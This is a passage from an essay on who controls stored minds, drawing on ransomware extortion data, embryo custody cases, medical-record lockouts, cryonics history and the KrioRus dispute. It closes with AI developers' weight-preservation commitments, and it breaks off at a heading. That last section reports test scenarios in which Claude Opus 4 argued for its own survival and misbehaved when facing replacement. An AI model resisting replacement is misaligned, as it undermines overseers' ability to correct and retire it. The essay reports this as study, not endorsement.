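Ransomware gangs already sell the return of files and a promise not to misuse the copies they keep, and such a custodian could offer a family the same two things. Ransomware is malicious software that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unscrambling them. The victims are mostly companies, hospitals, schools and councils. The security firm GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026).

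### A lock that only the attacker can open

Young and Yung worked out the principle in *Cryptovirology* (1996), years before the crime became common. Public-key encryption uses two keys, a public one that scrambles data and a private one that unscrambles it. The malicious program contains only the public key, so even an expert who understands the program completely cannot use it to recover the files. Some earlier programs had contained a secret key that an expert could extract and use to undo the damage.

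Young and Yung proved that the attacker would have no advantage if both sides had unlimited computing power, because anyone who studied the program and the damaged files could recover as much as the attacker could. They also proved that the attacker does have an advantage with real computers, because the attacker already has the private key and the victim cannot work it out in any reasonable time. The second proof assumes that the victim has no backup, and Young and Yung recommended making backups often.

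A ransomware attacker doesn't need to take the files, which stay on the victim's computers. Someone who broke into a storage firm could gain control over every mind in it without moving any of them. Stealing a human mind over a network would be slower. Over a 10-gigabit connection, an emulation of 1 petabyte, the low end of the estimate for a human-scale model, would take more than nine days to copy, compared with about 13 minutes for a terabyte of AI weights.

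### Double extortion

A victim with a good backup can recover encrypted files without paying. From about 2020, more gangs therefore also copied the data and threatened to publish it, a combination known as double extortion. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate, writes in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that the threat worked so well at first because victims could not tell what the attackers had taken, regulators were still adapting their rules on reporting stolen data, and many organizations saw payment as a way to make the problem go away.

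In early 2021 the gang CL0P skipped encryption altogether. It stole data from more than 100 organizations through a flaw in Accellion's file-transfer product, and Coveware estimates that close to a quarter of them paid. By the second quarter of 2026, attackers were copying data out in 76% of Coveware's cases, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). (Veeam owns Coveware and sells backup software, so it has a commercial reason to recommend backups over ransoms.)

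A threat to publish a stored mind is worse than a threat to publish ordinary records, such as a medical file, because a stranger who downloads the mind can run it.

### How many victims pay

In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of Coveware's clients paid their attackers, the lowest share it had recorded. Among clients whose attackers stole data without encrypting anything, 15% paid. Veeam puts Coveware's average for 2025 at 24%, down from 77% at the start of a seven-year series. Payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment. The median payment was $400,000 and the average was just over $1 million.

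Neither Coveware's clients nor GuidePoint's are a representative sample. GuidePoint negotiated for 29 victims in the same quarter, and Hinton reports that just under 21% of them, about six, paid. A year earlier, half had paid. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, counts payments instead of clients. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis found about $820 million in ransomware payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024, and expected the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identified more payments. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis put the payment rate at 78.9% in 2022, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025.

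The last fall in the payment rate is surprisingly steep for a year in which total payments hardly changed. But gangs claimed 50% more attacks that year. If the rate is a share of those claims, the number of victims who paid fell by only about a third, and the gangs made up the lost money with larger demands. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a much higher number. The security company surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries whose organizations had been attacked in the past year. Among organizations whose data the attackers encrypted, 48% paid, about the same as in the previous four years. But attackers encrypted data in only 56% of attacks, so these payers make up about 27% of all the organizations attacked. That share is close to Chainalysis's figure, though it excludes organizations that paid only to keep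 stolen data private.

Paying for a decryption key usually gets some of the data back. In a Sophos survey published in 2022, organizations that paid recovered 61% of their data on average, and only 4% recovered everything. A company can often manage with that much and reconstruct the rest from emails and paper, but a mind restored from 61% of its record might be a different person, or might not run at all.

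### Why fewer victims pay

Companies have got better at restoring their own systems. The Record also reports that police have broken up several large gangs, leaving smaller groups whose software is often so poor that experts can undo the damage without a key. Large companies increasingly decline to pay, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*, and smaller ones negotiate smaller payments.

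The other reason is that theft has partly replaced encryption, and victims have learned that paying a thief gets them little. A company that pays still has to notify regulators and customers in most cases. Coveware argues that once a company's systems are running again and only the stolen copy is at stake, whether to pay becomes a legal question rather than a question of the company's survival.

The victims who still pay tend to have more at stake. Much of the 176% jump in the average payment Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026 came from law firms that paid after the Silent Ransom Group stole their clients' confidential records. A family whose mother exists only on one disk would have even more reason to pay, so the low overall payment rate is weak evidence of what families would do.

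### Promises to delete

A victim who buys a decryption key can test it within minutes, but one who pays for stolen data to be deleted gets only a message, or sometimes a video, saying that the data is gone.

In February 2024 the gang ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told the Senate that the company had paid $22 million in bitcoin. ALPHV disappeared with the money, apparently without sharing it with the associate who had carried out the attack, and the associate claimed to still have the data. In April a group called RansomHub demanded another payment and posted samples of the data.

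PowerSchool, whose software keeps student records for school districts across North America, paid a ransom after a data theft in December 2024. It received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the files. In May 2025 the company confirmed that somebody was using data from the same theft to extort school districts.

LockBit was once the world's most active ransomware gang, and many advisers thought it had too much future business at stake to cheat. Veeam reports that when Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces raided LockBit in February 2024, they found data from paying victims that the gang had promised to delete. In *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), Coveware acknowledges that the usual advice was wrong and that discovering this took a long time.

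Even a thief who intends to delete the data may lose control of it first. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole sales records that the software company Klue held for its customers. Klue reportedly paid, and told customers that Icarus said it was taking steps to delete the records. Another group then turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names, probably because it had hacked Icarus. A few months later somebody leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which included the names of several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

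The gang's leaders, the associate who broke in, whoever sold the access, and anyone else who made a copy may all have the same stolen files. A genuine video of one person deleting a copy therefore doesn't show that the others have deleted theirs. If four people each have a copy and each has an independent 90% chance of deleting it as promised, the chance that all four do is about 66%.

Insurers can discipline kidnappers because everyone can see whether a hostage comes home. A victim can't see whether a ransomware gang has deleted stolen data, so the gang can break its promise every time and keep a good reputation. Suppose it keeps all the data it has promised to delete, and the data of one victim in fifty becomes public over the next few years. Of 200 victims who paid, four will have been exposed and 196 will appear to have got what they paid for. An adviser who looks at those results will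 conclude that the gang is 98% reliable.

Veeam accepts that payment can reduce the risk of publication for a while, so it may still be worth something. Ray Umerley, Coveware's head of security, advises boards to ask whether paying would change the likelihood, timing or severity of harm. If publication would cost a company $10 million and payment lowers the probability of publication from 60% to 40%, payment is worth at most $2 million. If payment removed the risk entirely, it would be worth up to $6 million.

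A stolen mind would be harder to value this way, because a thief could still use a skilled or well-loved mind decades later, when stolen passwords and price lists would be out of date. The thief could also run it privately, and the family might never find out. Veeam advises companies to assume that stolen data is permanently out of their control, and a family would have to assume the same about the mind.

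### Whether to ban payments

The main argument for banning ransom payments is that each one funds further attacks on other people, as in kidnapping, and a victim in a hurry has little reason to care. A ban would also spare executives from deciding under pressure whether to pay, and would take away the attacker's hope that a larger threat might change their minds.

Britain plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Home Office consulted on the ban in January 2025, along with a system for checking payments by everybody else and compulsory reporting. Ministers confirmed the ban on December 3, 2026. It will cover hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs, among others. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) calls it the first of its kind, although North Carolina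 and Florida already forbid their public agencies to pay. The ban is not yet law, and the government plans to include it in the National Security Bill.

The government has dropped, or at least no longer mentions, the second proposal. It would have made victims outside the ban tell officials before paying, so that officials could stop payments that broke sanctions. Under the new plan, officials will learn of a payment only after the victim has made it. Medium and large organizations must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin 2026).

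Opponents doubt that attackers will notice which victims the ban covers. Many gangs attack anyone with an exposed weakness, and the government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure, for security reasons. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim may pay, a spokesperson did not answer. Jamie MacColl of the defense think tank RUSI also doubted that the ban would change attackers' behavior, according to RUSI's *UK moves forward with plans for mandatory reporting of ransomware attacks* (2025).

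Attacks are also cheap. The Record cites an average price of $439 for access to a company's network. At Chainalysis's median payment for 2025, an attacker covers that cost if about one victim in 135 pays. The attacker also spends time and risks prison, but a ban on payments could still leave the business profitable if most victims obeyed it and a few evaded it. Public bodies have not been especially reluctant to pay so far. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government organizations paid, the highest share of any sector.

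A ban also hurts victims who cannot recover by themselves. Veeam describes attacks on two casino companies within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days. If the victim is a hospital, patients bear some of the loss. Some victims would presumably pay in secret and hide the attack from the police, which would undermine the reporting rules.

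Compulsory reporting is less drastic. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report a ransomware payment within 72 hours. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Extortion and Ransomware (Reporting)*, the sponsor of a British reporting bill told Parliament that the scheme had been successful so far. A 2022 US law gives critical infrastructure operators 24 hours to report a payment, but left the details and the starting date to regulators. Reports help the police trace money and warn others, but they don't by themselves make attacks less profitable.

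A ban on paying ransoms for stored minds would be much harder on a family than the British ban is on a council. A council can rebuild its tax records at great expense, and the government can help to pay for it, but a family forbidden to pay would have to leave their mother on the disk. It would be fairer to require storage firms to arrange a usable copy elsewhere, and to ban payments only once families had another way to get the person back.

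### When the custodian holds the backup

The standard defense against ransomware is an independent backup, which leaves the attacker able to demand money only for not publishing the data. A stored mind's custodian, however, also holds the backup. A firm might keep ten copies of the mind in ten data centers, which would protect it against fires, failing disks and most outside attackers, but the firm could still refuse to run any of them. A preserved brain has even less protection, because it is a single physical object that nobody can duplicate.

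The cost of storing a second copy depends on whether it contains the brain images or the finished emulation. Large cloud companies have charged about $1 a month to keep a terabyte in their slowest storage. At that price, the images needed to map one human brain would cost at least $12 billion a year to store, and a finished emulation would cost $12,000 to $36,000 a year.

To be independent, the second keeper needs a different building, a different owner, the legal right to run the mind, and hardware and software that can do it. Someone has to check periodically that the copy still works, and the first custodian must be unable to delete or overwrite it. A backup that updates automatically would copy any edits the custodian made, so the second keeper should keep older versions. If the custodian edits its own copy, anyone who can compare it with an older version will see that they differ. If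 there are three copies and one differs from the other two, that one has probably been edited.

If another keeper has an equally good copy and the two compete, the salvage dealer's demand falls from 99 years of labor to about 2. But each keeper could also run the mind in secret, sell it or let somebody steal it. Suppose each keeper has a 20% chance of losing the record or refusing to restore it, and a 2% chance of misusing it or letting a thief do so. If the keepers act independently, the chance that all *n* fail to restore the mind is 0.2^*n*, and the chance that at least one copy is misused is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

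| Keepers | Chance that nobody restores the mind | Chance that someone misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.8% |

The second copy removes most of the danger of never waking up, and later copies remove very little, but each copy adds nearly 2 percentage points to the risk of misuse. If the person considers misuse exactly as bad as never waking, three copies are best. If they consider it five times as bad, two are best, and if more than about eight times as bad, a single custodian is best. Hanson's fear that one stolen copy could become millions of slaves suggests that some people would choose a single custodian.

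These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic. Two firms in the same country may obey the same order to withhold a mind, and two that run the same software may be breached by the same attacker. In either case, the second copy protects the mind less than the table implies.

Encrypting the second copy and withholding the key from its keeper would reduce the risk of misuse. But someone has to hold the key, and anyone who holds it alone can charge for it, as a ransomware gang does.

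Adding a keeper is also much easier than removing one. Someone who decides that three keepers are too many can ask one to delete its copy, but will have no better proof of the deletion than PowerSchool had.

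## Lawful custodians who refused release

Most custodians of stored minds will probably get them honestly, from customers who sign a contract and pay a fee. Such a custodian may still refuse to hand over a mind because it thinks the move is unsafe, wants its bill paid first, or believes that it is the rightful keeper. Clinics, software vendors, hospitals and cryonics firms have all refused release for reasons like these.

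### The embryo in Norfolk

In 1986 Steven York and Risa Adler-York began fertility treatment at the Jones Institute in Norfolk, Virginia. Four attempts failed, and the couple moved to California during this time. On the last attempt, in May 1987, doctors fertilized six eggs, transferred five embryos and froze the sixth. A year later the Yorks asked to move the frozen embryo to a clinic in Los Angeles. Steven York, a doctor, planned to carry it there on a commercial flight in a cold container. The institute refused in June 1988 and again in August, and the couple sued.

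The institute demanded nothing in exchange for the embryo, but its refusal meant that the Yorks could use the embryo only by returning to Norfolk as the institute's patients. A custodian might gain repeat business from such a refusal.

In *York v. Jones* (1989), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that the freezing agreement had created a bailment, although neither side had said it wanted one. Under Virginia law, a bailment exists when someone lawfully possesses a thing and has a duty to account for it as another's property. When the purpose of the bailment ends, the holder has an absolute obligation to return the thing.

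The institute had drafted the agreement, so the court read it strictly against the institute. The agreement was written in the couple's voice and referred to "our pre-zygotes", the institute's term for newly fertilized eggs. It gave the couple the main responsibility for deciding what happened to them, and it limited storage to the time the couple remained active patients. If they divorced, a property settlement would determine who owned the embryos. Even a clause denying liability for damage counted against the institute, because the institute had recognized a duty to account for the embryo by including it.

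The institute replied that the agreement allowed only three fates for a frozen embryo: donation to another couple, donation to research, or thawing. The court noted that these applied only if the Yorks no longer wanted a pregnancy, and they still wanted one. The institute also relied on a Virginia law that requires a committee to review research on human subjects. It argued that the Yorks had no right to a transfer between clinics because its committee had never considered such transfers. The court answered that this did not cancel the contract. Otherwise, a custodian could keep everything it held by never writing a procedure for returning it.

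The Yorks had also sued in detinue, an old kind of lawsuit for recovering a particular thing rather than its price. In Virginia, the plaintiff must have a property interest in the thing and a right to immediate possession. The thing must be identifiable and have some value, and the defendant must have had it at some point before the suit. A plaintiff can sue a bailee as soon as the bailee refuses a demand to return the thing. The court found that the Yorks had properly alleged all of this.

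The court did not order the institute to release the embryo, though. It refused the institute's request to dismiss the case, which let the Yorks go on to trial. In deciding such a request, a judge reads the allegations in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs and asks whether they would support a claim. Arizona State University's account of the case, *York v. Jones (1989)*, infers that the two sides settled, since the dispute never reached a higher court. The best-known American case on recovering an embryo from a clinic therefore never decided that the clinic had to return it, although the prospect of a trial must have strengthened the couple's bargaining position.

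A month before the ruling, the court had also refused to order an immediate transfer, because neither the embryo nor the couple would suffer irreparable harm in the short time before trial. A judge could easily say the same about a mind that is switched off, even though a custodian can copy or edit a mind in that time, which no clinic can do to an embryo. A sensible interim order would forbid the custodian to run, copy or change the record, and have a neutral keeper take a sealed copy on the first day.

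The medical college behind the institute also argued that, as an arm of the state of Virginia, it was immune from suit in federal court. The court disagreed, mainly because the state would not have to pay any judgment. The college owned its property and issued its own bonds, and city councils and a private foundation appointed its board. A government agency that kept stored minds and paid its bills from the state treasury would have a much better claim to immunity.

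### Suing for the return of a mind

Suppose a storage firm holds the only copy of a woman's emulation, and her daughter sues in detinue to move it to another firm. The daughter can easily prove that the record has value and that the firm possesses it, but her own property interest in it is harder to prove. If the mother signed the storage contract, the daughter must show that she inherited her mother's rights under it.

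The firm might also argue that she has no right to immediate possession because the storage fees are unpaid. Nobody raised that argument against the Yorks, but it is a strong one for ordinary goods. A commercial warehouse in the United States generally has a lien on what it stores, so it can keep the goods until the owner pays and may eventually sell them to cover the bill. If the same rule applied to stored minds, a custodian could legally set conditions on restoration whenever it was owed money.

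An English case suggests that a lien might not cover a mind stored as data. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to release it until the publisher paid. The Court of Appeal held that a lien requires something a person can physically possess, which a database is not. That reasoning would help the daughter contest the lien, but it would also weaken any claim she made in bailment or detinue, which traditionally depend on physical possession too. She could demand the return of a disk that her mother had owned, but if the firm had copied the mind onto its own disks, she might have only a claim for breach of contract.

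She would also have to specify what she wanted returned, because a firm can hand over a perfect copy of a mind and keep others, whereas a clinic that sends away an embryo no longer has it. An order to return the mind would need to cover every copy, and checking that the firm had complied would be as hard as checking that a ransomware gang had deleted stolen data.

### Dividing embryos between former spouses

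Treating a frozen embryo as property gave the Yorks a way to recover it, but it also exposes the embryo to the rest of property law. Barakat (2023), in *Judge's use of slavery law to rule that frozen embryos are 'chattel'*, reported on Honeyhline and Jason Heidemann, a divorced couple in Fairfax County, Virginia, with two embryos in storage. She wanted to use them because cancer treatment had left her infertile. He objected to becoming a father against his wishes. She sued under a state law for dividing jointly owned "goods and chattels".

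Judge Richard Gardiner at first ruled for Jason Heidemann, reasoning that embryos could not be bought or sold and so were not goods. When Heidemann's ex-wife's lawyer asked him to reconsider, Gardiner researched the history of the law and found that before the Civil War it had also applied to enslaved people. He drew parallels with old custody disputes over enslaved people, which neither side's lawyers had mentioned. He also decided that nothing prohibited selling embryos after all, and concluded in a preliminary opinion that they could count as goods or chattels. Susan Crockin, a Georgetown scholar of reproductive law, called the opinion "repulsive" and knew of no other American judge who had held that people could buy and sell embryos.

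The ruling is alarming as a precedent for stored minds, even without the slavery cases. When co-owners cannot divide their goods equally, the Virginia statute lets a court order a sale and split the money. If two brothers inherited their father's emulation and could not agree about restoring him, a judge might order him sold to the highest bidder.

In March 2025 another Fairfax judge, Dontaè Bugg, ruled the other way. He held that the embryos were not goods or chattels under the statute, and he criticized the reliance on slavery-era law. He also observed that the two embryos would grow into different people, so one could not replace the other.

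Bugg's result is the better one, but his point about uniqueness would not help a stored mind. Two exact copies are interchangeable until somebody runs them, so a court could give each brother a copy and call the division equal. Each would then have sole power over a complete father. But refusing to divide the property leaves the record where it is, so if the brothers cannot agree and no court will decide between them, the storage firm keeps their father and goes on charging for him.

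### Records locked over a bill

In 2014 a software vendor locked a small medical practice in Maine out of its patient records during a payment dispute. Vendors can do this with a "kill switch", a feature that blocks the customer's access to the data. The practice needed those records every day to treat people who had no part in the dispute.

A lockout can force a customer to pay money it doesn't owe. Suppose a vendor claims $20,000 and a practice believes it owes only $8,000. If the lockout costs the practice $3,000 a day and a judge would take more than four days to restore access, paying the disputed $12,000 is cheaper than waiting. The vendor then gets the full $20,000, even if the practice would have won in court.

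In 2016, the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office for Civil Rights ruled out vendors' use of a kill switch to block a medical practice's access to its records in a payment dispute. Its guidance, *May a business associate of a HIPAA covered entity block or terminate access*, applies HIPAA, the federal law on health information privacy and security. According to the office, a vendor that does this violates the privacy rule because it uses patients' information for a purpose the rule does not permit. It also violates the security rule, which requires a vendor to keep records available as well as confidential, so that the practice can open and use them on demand. Nor may a vendor block records that the practice needs to give patients access to their own information.

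The vendor can still sue for its fees, much as Maryland's ship captains could still sue for an unpaid fare.

A law on stored minds should copy another provision of the guidance, under which a medical practice breaks the rules if it signs a contract giving up its ability to reach its own records. The practice therefore cannot trade away its access for a lower price, and a vendor gains nothing by hiding such a clause in the small print. The parties can still agree that the vendor will destroy records or merge them with other data so that nobody can separate them again. People entering storage would need this protection more than a medical practice does, because a dying customer is in no position to negotiate.

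Returned records are of little use if nobody can read them. *New Resources to Help Providers Maintain Access to Protected Health Information*, from the federal office for health IT (ONC), warns that a departing vendor may supply data in its own format, which the practice's new system cannot display properly. The new software may then fail to warn a doctor that two drugs interact. ONC recommends contracts that specify the format and expressly ban kill switches. A firm could similarly frustrate a family by handing over a mind that runs only on the firm's private software. The duty to return a mind should include providing whatever another custodian needs to run it.

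All of this depends on a regulator, because patients cannot sue under HIPAA themselves. The guidance does not have the force of law, although the rules it interprets do. The guidance also shows how much protection information can get without anybody deciding who owns it, since the office considered who needed the records and not whether they belonged to the practice, the vendor or the patient.

### Patients who cannot go home

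Some hospitals detain patients who have not paid their bills. Robert Yates, Tom Brookes and Eloise Whitaker reviewed the practice for the London policy institute Chatham House in *Hospital Detentions for Non-payment of Fees* (2017). They found it in several countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, and thought it likely that hospitals detained hundreds of thousands of people a year. This is a rough guess, because hospitals have little reason to report detentions. Some hospitals also keep the bodies of dead patients until the relatives pay.

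A detained patient cannot earn the money to pay the hospital, so the pressure falls on the family. The debt may also grow while they collect the money. If a patient owes $300 and the family can raise $5 a day, they will clear the bill in 60 days. If the hospital adds $4 a day for the bed, they will need 300 days, and if it adds $5, they will never clear it. A storage firm that charged fees for the time it refused to release a mind would put the family in the same position.

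In 2015 Kenya's High Court ruled for two women, Maimuna Awuor and Margaret Oliele, whom Pumwani Maternity Hospital in Nairobi had detained because they could not pay their bills. The court held that the detention was unlawful even though the women owed the money, found that it violated their rights, and awarded them damages.

Many of these patients have no savings and no employer whom a creditor could pursue. A hospital that treats and releases everyone but collects from almost nobody may have to close or turn people away. Yates and his colleagues saw public funding of health care as the solution. Without such funding, a ban on detention would protect the patients who were admitted, but hospitals might admit fewer people. The same difficulty arises if a salvage dealer may recover only his costs.

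The ruling has a different legal basis from the Yorks' case. Awuor and Oliele had a right to liberty and could go to court in their own names once they were out, so they did not need to prove that anyone had a property interest in them.

### When relatives stopped paying

In the early years of cryonics, the danger usually came from the families. Perry (1992), in a history for the magazine *Cryonics*, lists 17 documented freezings through 1973, of which 16 ended in failure. Relatives were typically supposed to keep paying for liquid nitrogen, and typically they stopped. One man stayed frozen for two weeks before his family refused to pay. Another man's son moved to Australia and lost interest in the payments. The one success, James Bedford, also depended on a relative. His son kept him in several places for about two decades before handing him over to Alcor, a cryonics organization in Arizona.

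The Cryonics Society of New York required relatives to supply the storage capsule. If they stopped paying, the society transferred the patient, usually to a relative, and then gave the capsule back, so it never took direct responsibility for thawing anyone. The patients thawed, but a court applying *York v. Jones* would probably not have faulted the society, because it had met a bailee's duty to return what the depositors had left with it.

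Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, kept several bodies in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. He said he maintained the first capsule, which held four people, for a year and a half after relatives stopped paying. Then he apparently let them thaw without telling anyone. In all, nine people thawed at Chatsworth.

Relatives sued and won nearly $1 million. The court found that Nelson had committed fraud and that he and the mortician who helped him had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The mortician's insurer paid $400,000. Nelson, who had no insurance and little money, paid only about $18,000 in lawyers' fees. The damages compensated relatives for their own suffering. The law treated the nine people in the vault as dead throughout and recognized no loss to them.

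Samuel Berkowitz's case is harder to blame on money. His family had him frozen in 1978 and stored with Trans Time, a firm in California. When they began to lose interest or run short of funds, they were offered free storage for his frozen head. The family was entitled to decide, and they refused the offer and had him thawed and buried in 1983.

Perry concludes that only people who have arranged their own preservation should look after the frozen, because they will fight for a stranger when relatives give up. Such people do have a reason to want the service done well, since they expect to need it themselves. But the founders of the Russian firm KrioRus also wanted to be frozen, and they still fought over their patients.

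### The fight over KrioRus

Valeria Udalova, who also uses the name Valeria Pride, and Danila Medvedev were among the founders of KrioRus in the mid-2000s. They were a couple and later separated. By 2021 the firm held the bodies or brains of about 80 people and stored the whole bodies in large insulated tanks north-east of Moscow.

That September, Udalova's people used a crane to load several tanks onto trucks, and police stopped them nearby. According to Protos' *Ex-boss of Russian cryonics firm behind $14M ICO allegedly flees*, a KrioRus specialist on Medvedev's side said most of the liquid nitrogen had ended up on the ground. Medvedev told Russian television that Udalova had escaped with somebody's brain. He had already filed several lawsuits over a rival company she registered in 2019.

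Udalova said that Medvedev had made a false report to the police and that her side had "all the documents of title to the tanks", Tangermann reported in *Woman Accused of Stealing Cryogenically Preserved Human Bodies*. She also described the conflict as an attempt by others to seize the company. Much of this reached English readers through tabloids, and Tangermann advised treating it with strong skepticism. Both sides agreed that the patients should stay frozen but disagreed about who should have them.

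Udalova's claim to own the tanks mattered because KrioRus stores up to ten people in each one. Whoever owns a tank in practice controls everyone in it, and their families may have no idea which founder they would prefer. Udalova later persuaded the police that she was the acting director and owned the tanks, and she moved them to a new building in the Tver region.

In *On the Incapacity of Cryonized People*, the Russian legal scholar Mikhail Kleandrov (2024) describes a later suit in which two members of the company asked the Moscow Arbitration Court to expel its director and end her powers. They alleged that she had stayed on after her term expired, filed company changes based on minutes that not all the members could have signed, and registered a second company with the same name and address. They also complained that they did not know what was happening to the firm's "material and non-material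 assets". Kleandrov wonders whether that means the patients. In February 2023 the court refused to remove her but ordered the company to hand over its documents for 2018 to 2021. Appeals in June and August apparently failed.

In the ForkLog interview *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, Udalova says she is now the sole owner, which she thinks rules out further corporate conflicts. It does, but it also leaves no one inside the firm who could object to what she does with its 106 patients. She plans to turn the company into a trust eventually.

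### A price to be agreed later

The KrioRus contract leaves more to the custodian's discretion than any redemptioner's agreement did. The 2014 draft that Kleandrov examined runs for 100 years and renews automatically for 25 years at a time. The company will try to revive the patient when it decides that revival is medically feasible and economically justified, given how much the customer paid. A further agreement will set the cost of revival and the company's fee, based on conditions at the time.

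A relative, not the patient, would usually negotiate that agreement, and in 100 years the relative will be dead. The company could then set any price, with nobody to negotiate against it, or decide that revival was not economically justified. Udalova told ForkLog that the contract covers revival but that the initial fee will not pay for it. She is building up a fund from businesses, property and other assets that clients leave to it. This is better than relying on relatives, but the custodian would control both the patients and the money for reviving them, and would keep the money for as long as it judged that the time for revival had not come.

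If the customer misses payments, the company can cancel the contract without a refund. It may then keep only the patient's head, give the patient to relatives or bury the remains. In the same interview Udalova discusses a chatbot that imitates a dead friend named Igor, whose brain KrioRus stores. She says nobody should be able to "kill" such digital copies because someone failed to pay for hosting, a principle that would protect her frozen clients just as well. She wants automatic payments from a deposit to keep the copies running for centuries.

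Kleandrov puts the chance that KrioRus will still exist in a century at about zero, and notes that hardly any Russian business has lasted that long in the same legal form. Even a firm with only a 1% chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of surviving 100 years, and at 3% a year the chance falls below 5%. A century-long contract therefore needs to name the next custodian and require the first to transfer everything the next one will need.

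### When the depositor is the deposit

The Yorks wanted a clinic to give them their embryo, which it stored under an agreement they had signed. They were awake to enforce the agreement and could have sued if the clinic had let the embryo thaw. A person who signs a storage contract and then goes into storage is both the depositor and the property that the firm, as bailee, has a duty to return. That person cannot enforce the contract or sue while in storage.

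A court order to hand over the record would not get the mind running, and somebody else would have to receive the record. Judges readily order people to give up things but are much more reluctant to order a long and expensive service such as restoration. Detinue, a legal action to recover wrongfully held property, is still valuable if a second custodian is willing to restore the mind on better terms, because it can let the family accept that offer. If no such custodian exists, the family would recover only the stored record.

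The right to sue would usually pass to the heirs, whose interests may differ from the mind's. If a woman could reclaim her house once restored, the children living in it have a reason to leave her in storage. Owners can also destroy what they own, so a court that treated a stored mind as the family's property would protect it from the custodian but not from the family. The Yorks' agreement let them choose to have their embryo thawed, and the New York relatives who took back their capsules were free to bury what was inside.

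Russian law offers frozen people even less, because it regards them as corpses. Udalova tells prospective KrioRus clients that a contract and a written or recorded statement of their wishes are enough for the company to proceed. One client, an engineer with cancer, paid 300,000 rubles and recorded his wishes in writing and on video, but his widow had him cremated. Kleandrov finds no basis for holding her liable.

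Kleandrov proposes extending legal capacity to the frozen as a new category of person, neither fully alive nor a corpse. He opposes simply declaring them alive, because storage firms would then be draining the blood of living people and putting them in liquid nitrogen. He also suggests creating an insurance fund, giving the state a deciding vote in how storage firms are run, and paying the pensions of frozen retirees into accounts for their revival. Much remains unsettled, including whether a frozen man's wife could remarry and who would get his apartment. A legislature could start with a narrower law that gives the frozen a right to be restored on the agreed terms, bars heirs from waiving that right, and provides a representative to enforce it who gains nothing from delay.

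Habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, already allows one person to apply on behalf of another who cannot. It would suit a stored mind better than detinue because it doesn't require anyone to own the prisoner. But it protects only those whom the law recognizes as persons. In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to apply it to Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. A stored mind's representative would first have to persuade a court that the mind is a person, while it was switched off and could not speak to the judges.

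The representative would also need to know what the client wanted. In 1990 Alcor froze a woman whose husband believed in cryonics. Her will turned out to state that she did not want to be frozen. He argued that she had revoked the will, which survived only as a photocopy, and fought the case through the California courts. He lost. The people at Alcor, who were sure they were saving her, had kept her for four years by the time her body was buried under a court order in 1994.

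## Offers made to AI models about their stored weights

AI is the only field in which people already discuss what a custodian might offer to something that could be a stored mind. An AI developer can ask a model what it wants before retiring it, which Alcor could not do with the woman it had frozen, and at least one developer does ask. Developers also keep the weights, so they decide whether a retired model ever runs again.

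People dispute whether these models have any interests. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, researchers disagree about how coherent a model's goals are, and nobody can yet settle whether models have experiences. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says in the article that bargaining only requires models to act as if they can make deals. Coercion requires more, because nobody can coerce a thing that has no interests. Any charge of coercion against an AI developer therefore assumes that the model has interests, which it may not.

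### Keeping the weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model the company uses heavily in-house after making the commitment, for at least as long as the company exists. Before storing a model, Anthropic interviews it and records any preferences it has about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked the company to standardize the interviews and to give more help to users who had grown attached to a model, and Anthropic did both.

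Anthropic's reasons for keeping its models' weights are partly practical. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. A model that expects its developer to keep its weights may have less reason to resist being replaced.

Running old models costs much more than storing them, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. The next month, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic said that paying users could still talk to the model. Opus 3 had also asked for somewhere to share its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays and can veto them, but do not edit them. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

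Anthropic asks for nothing in return for these promises, so by the baseline test they are neither threats nor offers. But they affect how to judge its later proposals. Since it has promised to preserve its released models, "cooperate or we delete your weights" would be a threat. Unless retiring a model creates a duty to bring it back, "cooperate and we will run you again" would probably be an offer, because the company has promised only to store its models.

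### Paying a model to cooperate

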